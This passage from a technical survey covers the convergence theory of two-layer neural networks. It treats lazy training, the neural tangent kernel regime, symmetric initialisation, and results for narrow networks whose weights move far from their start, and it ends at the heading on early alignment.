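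q = ‖f(w_0) − y‖ · ‖D²f‖/‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1, where f(w_0) is the vector of starting outputs and D²f contains the second derivatives. Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies D²f by α and ‖J‖² by α², so q falls in proportion to 1/α if the starting error stays bounded. A zero starting output guarantees this.

A model with a single parameter shows the effect. Let f = α(w² − 1), start at w = 1, where the output is zero, and train towards the label 1. The solution is w = √(1 + 1/α). For α = 1, the weight moves to 1.41 and the slope of f with respect to w increases by 41%. For α = 100, the weight moves only to 1.005 and the slope increases by 0.5%, so the model stays almost linear in w during training. The scaling works here because the output starts at zero. If f = αw² with α = 100, the output starts at 100, and training has to reduce w from 1 to 0.1, which reduces the slope by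 90%.

Chizat and colleagues proved a convergence theorem from this argument. Suppose that the model is smooth, its starting output is zero, and the smallest singular value σ of Jᵀ is positive. For the squared loss, gradient flow then converges exponentially to zero error once

α > 32 ‖y‖ · ‖J‖ · B/σ³,

where B bounds how fast J changes as the weights move, and J and B refer to the model before scaling. The width does not appear explicitly. As α grows, the distance that the weights move shrinks as 1/α, and so does the largest difference between the trained model and its linear approximation at any time.

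A positive σ is essential for reaching zero loss. With fewer parameters than examples, gradient flow still converges when α is large, but generally to a local minimum with positive loss.

For two-layer networks with random, independent neurons, one can estimate q directly. The starting output is of order c√m, ‖J‖² is of order c²m, and the second derivatives are at most of order c, so for labels of fixed size q is at most of order

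1/√m + 1/(mc).

Cancelling pairs remove the first term, which comes from the starting output. The second term contains the product mc, which also determined the width in the stability condition for a general output scale. By this measure, 100 neurons with c = 1 are as lazy as 10,000 neurons with c = 1/√m, since mc = 100 in both cases. With c = 1/m, the mean-field scaling, the product is 1 at every width, so the bound never becomes small. Under this scaling, neurons move substantially even in an infinitely wide network.

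The training regime also depends on the scale of the starting weights. In *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) varied the scales of the two layers' starting weights as powers of the width. Some combinations give a linear regime, but with small enough starting weights, the weight vectors gather along a few directions early in training, so a very wide network behaves like a much narrower one.

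### Zero output, a large scale and any Gram matrix that is positive definite

The theorem of Chizat and colleagues does not cover the ReLU, because the ReLU's gradient is discontinuous. Symmetric initialisation gives a direct argument. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) at the actual finite width, and suppose it is positive.

With cancelling pairs, the initial error is ‖y‖ for every output scale c. As long as no neuron flips, H stays equal to H(0), and the earlier bound on how far each neuron travels at a general output scale becomes

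√n ‖y‖/(c m μ).

With probability one, no neuron starts on a hyperplane w·x_i = 0, so the smallest distance b between any neuron and any of these hyperplanes is positive. If c is large enough that every neuron moves less than b, no neuron ever crosses a hyperplane, and the loss goes to zero.

The required scale c can be very large. There are mn/2 distinct distances, and the smallest is typically about 2.5/(mn). For labels of size 1, c must therefore exceed about n²/(2.5μ), regardless of the width. For n = 1,000 and μ = 0.1, this is about four million.

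Width matters only because it makes H(0) positive definite. For inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere, the result in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* implies that md/2 need only exceed n by logarithmic factors. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a similar result for addition modulo p with quadratic activations. A width of about n/p, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for the network's own tangent kernel to fit all the training labels, so gradient descent can reach zero training loss without leaving the kernel regime.

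A theorem that guarantees convergence at mild width may still describe a network that behaves like a linear model. Whether the hidden weights learn useful features depends on how far they move relative to their initial size, and changing the output scale can make this relative movement arbitrarily small.

### Which proofs stay in the regime

The table groups the convergence results by the quantity that each proof controls. It describes the proofs, not what networks do at smaller widths.

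| Results | What the proof controls | NTK regime |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues; Song and Yang; Oymak and Soltanolkotabi; Das and Golikov | Distance of the hidden weights from their start | Inside |
| Arora and colleagues; Su and Yang | The same distance, with a separate decay rate for each group of eigenvectors | Inside |
| Munteanu and colleagues | Number of flips, which is small for the squared loss and zero for the logistic loss | Inside |
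| Ji and Telgarsky; Nitanda and colleagues | Distance from a reference point near the start | Inside |
| Nguyen; Polaczyk and Cyranka | Change in the hidden activations while the output layer fits the labels | Inside |
| Razborov | Distance and flips, for each layer's step size | Inside |
| Orthogonal inputs with cancelling pairs | Direction in which each neuron moves | Outside |
| Dana and colleagues | Growth of the neurons from a narrow start | Outside |
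| *When Both Layers Learn* | Growth of two neurons from small weights | Outside |

Theorems inside the regime let the weights move only a small distance compared with their starting length. Nguyen's proof for specially chosen starting weights is an extreme case, because in the limit the hidden layer does not move at all.

The calculation for orthogonal inputs does not limit how far the neurons' weights move. With 34 neurons and c = 1/√34, about 17 neurons are active at each training input, and each has to move by about 0.34 along that input to fit a label of size 1. The starting values of w·x_i have an average size of 0.8, so some of the neurons that move towards zero will become inactive. The proof still works because at least half of the active neurons stay active.

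A theorem can also combine a stable Gram matrix with neurons that move far. *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling* (2023) gives the neurons unequal output scales. The expected Gram matrix at initialisation is the same as with equal scales. The Gram matrix is a weighted sum of one matrix per neuron, none of which has negative eigenvalues. If many neurons with small weights barely move, their share of the sum keeps the smallest eigenvalue positive, and the few neurons with large weights can learn features.

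Guarantees for general architectures outside the neural tangent kernel regime are weaker. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers many architectures with smooth activations, including transformers. It proves that gradient descent with an ordinary step size reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point from almost every starting point. Outside a set of measure zero, every stationary point fits the data exactly, but the path may still approach a point inside that set, so the theorem does not guarantee zero loss. In one of Wang's examples, the condition on the architecture holds if a single layer near the output is wider than nd. This is a large width, a million neurons for 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions.

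### Experiments below the proven widths

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi tested how many parameters gradient descent needs to fit random data. They fixed n at 100, varied the width and the input dimension between 0 and 25, and trained ten networks for each pair. The inputs were random points on the unit sphere and the labels were independent standard normal numbers. They counted a run as successful if the error fell below 0.25% of the length of the label vector within 15,000 steps.

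Gradient descent began to succeed just above the curve md = n. With n = 200 the boundary was sharper and closer to the curve, so they suggested that md > (1 + ε)n may be enough for random labels. In ten dimensions with n = 100, this means slightly more than ten neurons, while their ReLU theorem requires about 100,000, ignoring constants. They did not measure whether the weights stayed near their initial values. The estimate √(n/(md)) for the weights' relative movement is close to 1 at this boundary, so these networks were probably outside the neural tangent kernel regime.

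Razborov measured the signs of the neural tangent kernel regime in ReLU networks with 100-dimensional inputs, training only the hidden layer. The labels were random and on the same scale as the initial outputs. Each run ended when the loss had fallen by a factor of at least ten billion, or as soon as the error increased. In the table, the row for 5,000 examples comes from a single run, the rows for 3,000 examples come from at most six runs each, and the other rows average ten runs. The relative movement is the distance Razborov measured, divided by √(md).

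| Width m | Examples n | Parameters per example | Smallest eigenvalue of H, end ÷ start | Pairs that flipped | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.96 | 8% | 19% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.73 | 23% | 79% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.56 | 34% | 189% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.36 | 42% | 361% |

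All of these runs converged, although the networks with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 examples needed a smaller step size. In the last row, the weights moved a distance of more than three times their starting length, and almost half of the neuron-example pairs flipped at least once. That network was far outside the regime by two of the three signs. But the smallest eigenvalue of H kept more than a third of its starting value, so the error could still shrink in every direction. Razborov concludes that there should be much room to improve the theorems, possibly up to n of order md.

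Whether gradient descent converges can also depend on the labels. When Razborov placed the whole initial error on a single example, 19 out of 20 networks with 100 neurons converged for n = 1,000, but none of 10 did for n = 2,000, even with a step size ten times smaller. These networks had five parameters per example. This suggests that the boundary md = n for random labels does not hold for every set of labels, although the runs stopped at the first increase in the error, so gradient descent might still have converged later. The result also fits the analysis behind the theorem, in which flips concentrated on a few inputs are one of two ways to leave the regime.

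In their experiments, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi made half of the output weights positive and half negative but drew all the hidden weights independently, and Razborov used random signs, so neither set of experiments used cancelling pairs. For random data and labels, a perfect fit requires neither the large widths in the theorems nor a starting output of exactly zero.

### Lazy networks on new data

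In the 2019 version of their paper, Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the accuracy of practical image classifiers. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10. They subtracted each network's starting function from its output and multiplied the result by a factor between 1 and 10⁷. Accuracy fell markedly as the factor grew, then levelled off. They also compared wide versions of two standard networks with their linearised counterparts and with methods that use fixed features.

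| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Fixed random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Fixed hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |

The linearised networks also fit the training data poorly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning: some eigenvalues are far smaller than others, so some components of the error shrink very slowly. The gap of about 30 points therefore reflects both slow training and poorer features. A specially designed linearised network had reached 77.4% by then, which closes only part of the gap. These accuracies come from networks of that period, and the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

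A cleaner test used artificial data in 100 dimensions, with labels from a network of three neurons. As the width grew, the error on new data increased with c = 1/√m but stayed close to zero with c = 1/m, the only one of the two scalings under which the neurons kept moving.

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, study what the hidden weights learn when they move, in networks where m, n and d grow in proportion. They describe features in the infinite-width kernel limit as often "stuck" at initialisation. In the proportional setting, a network with a frozen random hidden layer learns only the linear part of the target function.

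One large gradient step on the hidden layer adds roughly one useful direction to the weight matrix. If the two step sizes grow as m^α₁ and m^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step can add α₂/(1/2 − α₁) more directions, rounded down. At the same width, exponents of 0.4 and 0.45 give four more directions, while 0.2 for both gives none. If the second step reuses the data of the first, it can also find directions along which the target has no linear part. These results cover only the first two steps of training, so they do not show that such a network fits its training data.

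### A proved separation from kernel methods

Experiments cannot rule out that a better kernel would match a trained network. Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*, proved that for one family of targets no kernel of polynomial size can. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the target is

f*(x) = Σ_i a_i |v_i·x|, with i running from 1 to d,

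where the directions v_i are orthogonal vectors of length 1 and the positive weights a_i are all of order 1/d and sum to 1. Since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z), a ReLU network with 2d neurons can represent this target exactly.

Their network has at least 2d neurons and c = 1/m, and each output weight equals the length of that neuron's hidden weight vector. They train it with a modified gradient descent that stops updating a neuron once its weight vector becomes too long. When the numbers of neurons, samples and steps are polynomial in d, the network's mean squared error on new data is at most of order 1/d^(1+Q), for a small constant Q below 1/100. By contrast, every kernel method with polynomially many samples, and every linear model on polynomially many fixed features, has an error of at least order 1/d for some choice of the directions and weights.

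The 1/d comes from the expansion of |z| in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution. The constant and quadratic terms account for about 95.5% of the mean square of |z|, and the terms of degree four and higher account for the other 4.5%. For equal weights a_i = 1/d, the d directions contribute independently, so a model that learns only the constant and quadratic parts has an error of about 0.045/d. A larger kernel can fit a few more degrees, but with polynomially many samples it always leaves an error of order 1/d.

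Gradient descent fits the same low-degree parts first. The error then plateaus for a long time until the neurons align with the directions v_i. The neurons then fit all the higher degrees together, because the same directions appear in each. A kernel method fixes its features without using the labels, so it cannot adapt them to these directions.

The proved gap is very small, since the factor d^Q is at most d^0.01, which is about 1.15 when d is one million. The theorem also depends on Gaussian inputs, orthogonal directions and the modified algorithm. It shows that a network trained outside the regime can predict better than any kernel of polynomial size, but not whether arbitrary training labels are easier to fit there.

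### Whether the regime is worth studying

Critics say the regime is unrepresentative because its features barely change. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks with standard initialisation become lazy, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. Wang adds that the guarantees usually rely on very large widths and very small step sizes, and describe only a neighbourhood of the starting weights. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) calls the width conditions of the early theorems stringent.

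Razborov grants that the criticism has some basis, but replies that for regression the evidence of convergence outside the regime was "either fragmentary or empirical at best". On this view, the regime is a simple case on which mathematicians can develop the tools they will need for harder ones. This view has some support, since Razborov handled flips within a single step using the link between a_r² and ‖w_r‖², which Dana and colleagues also use for networks whose weights move far from their start.

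The convergence theorems and the results that show an advantage for feature learning partly concern different questions. The convergence theorems allow any labels, including random ones, which have no structure for the features to capture. The feature-learning results assume a target with a few important directions, or orthogonal ones, and measure the error on new data. A theorem about arbitrary labels can therefore describe fitting well but be a poor account of prediction.

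Razborov also writes that this line of work on convergence for arbitrary labels could become obsolete if a future explanation of why networks predict well depends on the labels and already implies that training converges.

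## Convergence of narrow networks whose weights move far

The stability proofs show that the Gram matrix H stays close to its starting value, which requires a large width or a large output scale. A smaller group of theorems allows the weights to move far and H to change by any factor. These theorems rely instead on a lower bound on the gradient at every point that training visits. Most of them need only a few neurons but make strong assumptions about the data.

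### A gradient bound along the path

The error equation holds for any weights, so under gradient flow the loss always satisfies

dL/dt = −eᵀHe,

where e is the vector of errors and H is the current Gram matrix, including the output layer's part if that layer trains. Dividing by L = ½‖e‖² gives the relative speed at which the loss falls,

μ(t) = 2eᵀHe/‖e‖²,

and therefore L(t) = L(0)·exp(−∫μ), where the integral runs from time 0 to t. The loss goes to zero exactly when this integral grows without limit. A constant H with a positive smallest eigenvalue is enough for that, but H may also change, as long as μ doesn't shrink too fast. H may even have zero eigenvalues if the error never lies along their eigenvectors.

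The simplest example has one neuron and one training input of length 1 with label 1. Suppose c = 1, both layers are trained, and both weights start at 0.01. H is the sum of the two squared weights, so it starts at 0.0002 and ends at 2, a ten-thousandfold increase. The output grows slowly at first, taking about 4.6 units of time to reach one half, and the remaining error then decays exponentially.

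Song and colleagues proved a lower bound on ‖∇L‖²/L, known as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, in a ball around the starting weights. Dana and colleagues bound μ(t) only along the path that gradient flow takes.

### Few neurons and nearly orthogonal inputs

Their theorem covers ReLU networks with c = 1/m in which both layers train. For inputs of length 1, let s be the spectral norm of XXᵀ − I, which measures how strongly different inputs interact and is zero when they are orthogonal. The theorem assumes that

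s < min|y_i| / (√n · max|y_i|)

and that each output weight starts at least as large as the length of its neuron's hidden weight vector. If m ≥ 4 log(n/δ), gradient flow then reaches zero loss with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is 47 neurons.

The proof begins with the gradient bound. Dana and colleagues speed up gradient flow by a factor of m to compensate for the small output scale, so the hidden layer's part of H has the entries

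H_ij = (x_i·x_j) · (1/m) Σ_r a_r², summed over the neurons that are on at both x_i and x_j.

Neuron r contributes a_r²/m times the squared length of Σ e_i x_i to eᵀHe, where the sum covers the inputs at which the neuron is on. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, this squared length is at least (1 − s) times the sum of the e_i². Adding up the neurons gives

eᵀHe ≥ (1 − s) Σ_i H_ii e_i², so μ ≥ 2(1 − s) · min_i H_ii.

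Only the diagonal of H matters now, and H_ii is positive if at least one neuron with a non-zero output weight is active at x_i. The activation patterns can change completely during training, provided that every example always has at least one active neuron.

The next step rules out that loss. Take an example with a positive label, and consider the neurons with positive output weights. For a neuron that is on at x_i,

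d(w_r·x_i)/dt = a_r [ (y_i − f(x_i)) + Σ_k (x_i·x_k)(y_k − f(x_k)) ],

where the sum covers the other examples at which the neuron is on. The sum is at most s‖e‖ in size, and ‖e‖ never grows. If the network starts with zero output, ‖e‖ is at most √n · max|y_i|, so by the assumption on s the sum is smaller than y_i. Suppose now that all the positive neurons are about to switch off at x_i. The output there is then close to zero or negative, the first term in the bracket is at least about y_i, and it outweighs the sum. The neurons therefore grow instead of switching off. If the output at x_i is positive, at least one positive neuron must be on there anyway. The same argument works for negative labels with signs reversed.

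The last step is to show that every example has an active neuron of the right sign at initialisation. By the earlier calculation for orthogonal inputs, the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most n(3/4)^m. The width condition makes this chance less than δ.

Of the three conditions in the stability proofs, width remains, but it is now needed only to ensure that every example has a suitable neuron, not to make H close to H∞. Near-orthogonality of the inputs replaces the lower bound on λ0.

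A zero starting output still helps. Dana and colleagues state their result for any initialisation scale, but their bound on the sum assumes that the starting error is no larger than the zero network's. Without that assumption, the proof requires s‖e(0)‖ < min|y_i|, so a larger starting output requires inputs closer to orthogonal. Initialising neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel gives ‖e(0)‖ = ‖y‖ at every scale and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged. The pairs also reduce the number of neurons in the example to 34.

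### Why the dimension has to be so large

For random inputs with n well below d, the norm s is about 2√(n/d). With labels of equal size, the condition is 2√(n/d) < 1/√n, or d > 4n². For a thousand examples, the input dimension d must therefore be at least about four million, which gives the 47 neurons about 190 million hidden weights.

The square in the condition on d comes from a worst-case estimate. Each inner product x_i·x_k is about 1/√d in size. If the errors on the other examples had independent random signs, the sum in the equation for w_r·x_i would be about √(n/d), and d would only need to be a multiple of n. But the errors and activation patterns depend on the inputs, so the proof allows for all n terms having the same sign, which gives n/√d.

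Experiments suggest that the worst case doesn't occur. Dana and colleagues trained networks on 100-dimensional inputs, where the theorem covers about five examples at most. With 39 neurons, training almost always reached zero loss for up to 2,900 examples and almost never for more than 3,100. These networks had about 3,900 weights, so the number of examples they could fit was close to the limit set by the parameter count. Above this range, the runs ended with about 0.6% of their starting loss.

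At a fixed width of 30 neurons, the threshold grew in proportion to d, which supports their hope of a proof for d ≥ Cn. When they varied the width from 50 to 400 neurons in 30 dimensions, the threshold grew more slowly than the width. Networks that fit the data exist for n up to order md, so the wider networks failed even where a perfect fit was possible.

The proof also covers some inputs that are far from orthogonal. Dana and colleagues extend the theorem to an orthogonal basis together with the negatives of its vectors, which gives 2d examples in d dimensions. As in the analysis of λ0, exactly opposite inputs cause no problem, because no neuron is active on both. If the inputs in a pair are only nearly opposite, neurons pointing in a few directions are active on both, and the proof fails.

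### What large output weights prevent

Gradient flow keeps a_r² − ‖w_r‖² constant, so a_r² never falls below the initial value of this difference. If that value is positive, the output weight a_r never reaches zero and so never changes sign. The proof uses this to show that a neuron with the right sign for an example keeps it, and that the neuron's contribution to H_ii stays above a positive constant.

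The same inequality gives a better bound once an example is nearly fitted. Since |a_r| ≥ ‖w_r‖ ≥ w_r·x_i, each active neuron's a_r² is at least |a_r σ(w_r·x_i)|, and summing over the active neurons gives H_ii ≥ |f(x_i)|. When f(x_i) is close to y_i, H_ii is therefore at least about |y_i|, regardless of the width or the starting weights.

Without the norm condition, training can fail even with orthogonal inputs and a good start. Dana and colleagues prove this for two neurons and two orthogonal inputs with labels of opposite sign. For example, let the labels be 100 and −50, and let both neurons start with hidden weights (1, 1) and output weights 0.01 and −0.01. The neurons form a cancelling pair, both are on at both inputs, and each label has a neuron whose output weight matches its sign.

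The first label is larger, so it dominates the gradient for the two output weights, which quickly become positive. The second label is −50, but neurons with positive output weights can only raise the output at the second input. Gradient flow therefore lowers their hidden weights in the direction of that input until both neurons switch off there. By then the output weights have grown to about 2.6, and the output at the first input is only about 8. From then on, the second example does not affect training, and the network predicts 0 for it.

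If the output weights had started at 1.5 and −1.5, just above the hidden vectors' length of 1.41, neither could have changed sign, and the negative neuron would have fitted the second example. Symmetric initialisation alone therefore does not guarantee a fit when both layers train. If the output weights are frozen, the same pair of neurons fits both labels.

Dana and colleagues note that PyTorch's default initialisation is very unlikely to satisfy this condition for every neuron. In their experiments, they drew the hidden weights, then gave each output weight the length of its hidden vector plus a random positive amount. They regard the condition as sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

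### Training speeds up as the neurons grow

Dana and colleagues report a guaranteed rate of order 1/n because they average the loss over the n examples, which divides every rate by n. For the summed loss used in the earlier sections, the rate is a constant that depends on the smallest label. Like the rate given by λ0, it does not depend on the width.

With orthogonal inputs, training can be faster than this. If one neuron fits k examples with labels of size y, and its two layers have equal size, then a_r² must be about m·y·√k. H_ii is then about y√k for these examples, and the rate for the averaged loss is of order √k/n. This rate is of order 1/n if each neuron fits a single example and 1/√n if a fixed number of neurons share all the examples. Dana and colleagues prove that any order in between can occur, and that for orthogonal inputs the rate never exceeds order 1/√n at a fixed width.

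They conjecture that random starts almost always lead to a rate of 1/√n. In 500 runs in 2,000 dimensions, with 1,000 to 2,000 examples, the measured rates fell roughly as 1/√n.

The rate therefore improves during training, from order 1/n at the start to order 1/√n once the neurons have grown. In the lazy regime, H and the rate stay nearly constant. Dana and colleagues also study an initialisation in which each neuron is active only on its own group of examples. As n grows, with time rescaled accordingly, the loss curve approaches a staircase with at most one drop per neuron. The drops sharpen slowly, as their relative duration is of order 1/log n.

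### Learning in jumps from a small start

Town and colleagues prove that such a staircase appears without the special grouping when the starting weights are very small. Their inputs are orthogonal with length 1, and c = 1. Each neuron starts with a hidden vector of length α in a random direction and an output weight of α or −α, so the norm condition holds with equality. They let α go to zero.

At α = 0 the network is at a saddle, a stationary point that is not a minimum. Near it the outputs are almost zero, and each neuron evolves on its own. Its hidden vector first turns towards ±D_r, with the sign of its output weight, where

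D_r = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, where the sum is over the examples on which neuron r was active at initialisation and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight.

The neuron then grows exponentially at the rate ‖D_r‖, so it reaches a size of order 1 after about log(1/α)/‖D_r‖. The neuron with the largest ‖D_r‖ reaches this size first and quickly fits all the examples in its sum, which drop out of the other neurons' sums. The other neurons turn towards their new directions and keep growing, more slowly than before if they have lost examples. The loss stays flat until the next neuron reaches a size of order 1. Town and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that predicts the order and times of the jumps without training the network. They prove that, with time measured in units of log(1/α), the path of the weights converges to the predicted one as α goes to zero.

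A numerical example illustrates this with six neurons and 64 orthogonal inputs in 64 dimensions. All the labels are positive, because neurons with positive and negative output weights would otherwise produce two overlapping staircases. The weights start at a scale of e^(−500), about 10^(−217), so the program stores the logarithm of the scale separately to avoid numerical problems.

A neuron that is on at half of the examples, with labels of mean square 1, grows at a rate of √32/64, or about 0.09. At a step size of 0.01, it would take about 570,000 steps to reach size 1. In the run, the loss first dropped after about 507,000 steps, because the fastest of the six neurons had a somewhat larger sum. The later drops also matched the algorithm's predictions, and training continued until the loss was below 10^(−20).

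Six neurons are barely enough for this problem, since a random draw of six covers every example only about 37% of the time. In general, interpolation requires every example to have a neuron of the right sign that starts active on it, which again takes a width of order log n. The theorem also has an upper limit on the width, exponential in n, which makes it unlikely that two neurons start with the same activation pattern on the relevant examples. With equal numbers of positive and negative labels, the probability bound is informative for widths well below 2^(n/4). Town and colleagues expect that treating neurons with the same pattern as one neuron could remove this limit.

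The result also describes which solution training finds. Half the sum of all the squared weights measures its size. The smallest possible value is

√(Σ y_i² over positive labels) + √(Σ y_i² over negative labels),

which two neurons achieve, one for each sign. For n labels of size 1, this is of order √n, whereas a network with a separate neuron for each example would need n. Town and colleagues prove that the network from the limit of small α needs at most

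5(√n₊ + √n₋) · max|y_i|,

where n₊ and n₋ count the positive and negative labels. Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples of its sign, so the sizes of successive neurons form a geometric series. If each fitted exactly half, the sum would be about 2.4 times the minimum for labels of equal size. The probability that the bound holds approaches 1 slowly, because its exponent grows only as the eighth root of the smaller of n₊ and n₋.

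In experiments with 32 examples, Town and colleagues found that when the initial weights were small, the size of the solution approached the minimum as the network got wider. With PyTorch's default initialisation, it kept growing with the width.

Like cancelling pairs of neurons, a small initialisation scale α keeps the network's initial output near zero. But it also shrinks the initial Gram matrix, so no positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue holds as α → 0, and the time to fit the data grows as log(1/α). Training can pass through plateaus where the gradient is almost zero even though the loss is not.

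### Two neurons and a linear target

The arguments for orthogonal inputs work for any non-zero labels. *When Both Layers Learn* instead assumes linear labels, y = β·x, with Gaussian inputs and a network of two neurons whose output weights have opposite signs. This network has 2d + 2 weights, so H always has zero eigenvalues once n exceeds that number. A gradient bound is still possible because the structure of the labels restricts the errors.

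The loss averaged over all Gaussian inputs has a continuum of bad stationary points. At each of them, both hidden vectors point in the same direction, and the network equals β·x on one side of zero and 0 on the other, so it fits only half of the inputs, as in the trap with one-dimensional inputs 1 and −1. These points have no direction of negative curvature along which gradient descent could easily escape.

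Away from these points, the averaged loss satisfies

‖∇L‖² ≥ 0.05 · min(a_1², a_2²) · L,

as long as the two hidden vectors are more than 90° apart. The proof shows that gradient descent enters this region and stays there. From a small start, the hidden vectors turn towards β and −β within a number of steps that does not depend on the starting scale. Both layers then grow, which takes longer the smaller the start, and the bound becomes strong enough for exponential convergence. Near-equality between each output weight and the length of its hidden vector again keeps the signs fixed. Finite steps disturb this balance slightly, and the proof bounds the total drift over all steps.

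With n ≥ Cd examples, the gradient on the training data stays close enough to the averaged gradient along the whole path, even though gradient descent reuses the same examples at every step. The probability of failure is at most of order exp(−c'd) for a constant c'.

This result relies on the two output weights starting with opposite signs. If they have the same sign, the network's output never changes sign and cannot match a linear target. With independent Gaussian output weights, the failure probability is therefore a constant that doesn't shrink with more data or a higher dimension. In experiments with the default initialisation, training got stuck only when the signs agreed, which happens half the time. For m neurons, the chance that all the signs agree is 2^(1−m), so a few extra neurons nearly remove the problem.

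The theorem therefore keeps only the opposite signs from symmetric initialisation. The hidden vectors are independent, and a small scale makes the output nearly zero.

### A gap in the weights

For linear networks, the difference a_r² − ‖w_r‖² leads to a convergence rate. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, study networks without an activation function. Neuron r has an input weight vector u_r and an output weight vector v_r, and the network outputs the average of v_r(u_r·x). The network can only represent linear functions, but the loss is still non-convex in the weights.

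With a single neuron and scalar input and output, the network computes uv·x. For a training input of 1, H is u² + v². Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, and u² + v² is at least |u² − v²|. So if u and v start with different absolute values, H has a positive lower bound throughout training, however far the weights move.

Zhang and Peyré extend this to any number of neurons, inputs and outputs. Their weight covariance matrix Σ contains the average over neurons of each product of two weights of the same neuron. They reverse the sign of the rows that belong to the output weights, and gradient flow leaves the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix unchanged. With q outputs, the gap g is the difference between the q-th and (q+1)-th smallest eigenvalues. So g is an eigengap in the strict sense, but of the weights instead of the data. For the single neuron it equals |u² − v²|.

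The theorem bounds the distance of the loss from its minimum at time t by

(initial distance) · exp(−2κgt).

For the squared loss, κ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of input coordinates. The rate therefore depends on both the data and the gap in the weights, which multiplies the data's contribution. The minimum loss is zero only if a linear function fits the labels.

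If the gap is zero, training can fail. Zhang and Peyré give an example with two inputs and two outputs in which no neuron has any weight on the second input or the second output. If the target maps the second input to the second output, the gradient is zero at the start and the network never learns.

The required width does not depend on n, but is proportional to the rank of the covariance of the neurons' initial weights, plus log(2/δ). If one layer starts at zero, this rank can be as small as the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller, and the initial output is also zero. With one output, that means random output weights and zero hidden weights, the extreme case of the norm condition of Dana and colleagues. This initialisation does not work for a ReLU network, because a neuron with zero hidden weights has no gradient if the slope at the kink is zero.

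### Guarantees that stop short of zero loss from a random start

Some theorems avoid strong assumptions on the inputs by proving less. In *Early Stage Convergence and Global Convergence of Training Mildly Parameterized Neural Networks*, Wang and Ma (2022) study how far the loss falls in the first steps. They use the squared loss and two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and assume that inner products between inputs are non-negative within a class and non-positive across classes. They also assume that any neuron that is off at one input is on at another input whose inner product with the first has absolute value at least a fixed positive constant. Starting from small weights, a network with order log(n/δ) neurons then lowers the averaged loss by a constant amount in order 1/η steps, where η is the step size.

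An explicit version of the theorem requires 144 log(2n²/δ) neurons and 44 steps of size 0.01. For n = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, that is about 2,750 neurons. The network may have fewer weights than there are examples, so the theorem cannot guarantee zero loss for every labelling.

For one-hot labels, Wang and Ma require only that no two inputs point in nearly opposite directions. In one version, six neurons lower the loss by at least 0.26 in 34 steps of stochastic gradient descent. These labels have no negative entries, so the network can lower the loss this way by learning a positive offset, and the result is little evidence that it can tell the classes apart. Wang and Ma also prove that the loss converges to zero on well-separated data for classification loss functions that decay exponentially.

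Wang's theorem for general architectures places almost no restrictions on the data. It is instructive because it proves that the Gram matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue at every step, yet does not reach zero loss. If λ_k is that eigenvalue at step k, the averaged loss is at most its starting value times the product of the factors

1 − η(1 − ηB/2) · 2λ_k/n,

where B bounds how fast the gradient changes along the path. Every factor is below 1, but their product goes to zero only if the eigenvalues λ_k do not shrink too fast. For example, the product of 1 − 1/k² over all k from 2 upwards is ½, so half of the loss could remain after infinitely many steps. Wang proves no uniform lower bound on the eigenvalues, and the theorem therefore guarantees only a small gradient.

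*A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) analyses the late stage of training. The labels come from a target network, and the result holds for any trained network with at least as many neurons as the target. If the loss is already below a certain threshold, gradient descent brings it to zero and aligns every trained neuron with one of the target's neurons.

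Wang and Ma note that the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition can fail near the minima of such networks, so Zhou, Ge and Jin prove a weaker inequality between the gradient and the loss. Their theorem does not explain how training from a random start brings the loss below the threshold, which is why Dana and colleagues consider such local results unsatisfactory.

The table lists what each theorem does with the three conditions of the stability proofs.

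| Result | Width | In place of a stable λ0 | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | order log n | nearly orthogonal inputs, one active neuron per example | output weights at least as large as hidden vectors |
| Town and colleagues | order log n up to exponential in n | orthogonal inputs | output tends to zero |
| *When Both Layers Learn* | 2 | linear labels, Gaussian inputs, n ≥ Cd | small, opposite output signs |
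| Zhang and Peyré | independent of n | gap in the weight covariance, times a constant from the data | no zero output needed |
| Wang and Ma, squared loss | order log n | separated classes | small |
| Wang | above nd in one layer | eigenvalue positive at each step, without a uniform bound | almost any |
| Zhou, Ge and Jin | at least that of the target | labels from a target network | loss already low |

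## When a wide network still fails or slows down

In most of the theorems above, extra neurons only make a perfect fit more likely, but this depends on the size of the starting weights and on the data. With small starting weights, there are data sets on which gradient flow stops short of zero loss however wide the network is. In two related problems the loss goes to zero, but a model with more parameters than it needs converges far more slowly than one with exactly enough.

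### Early alignment

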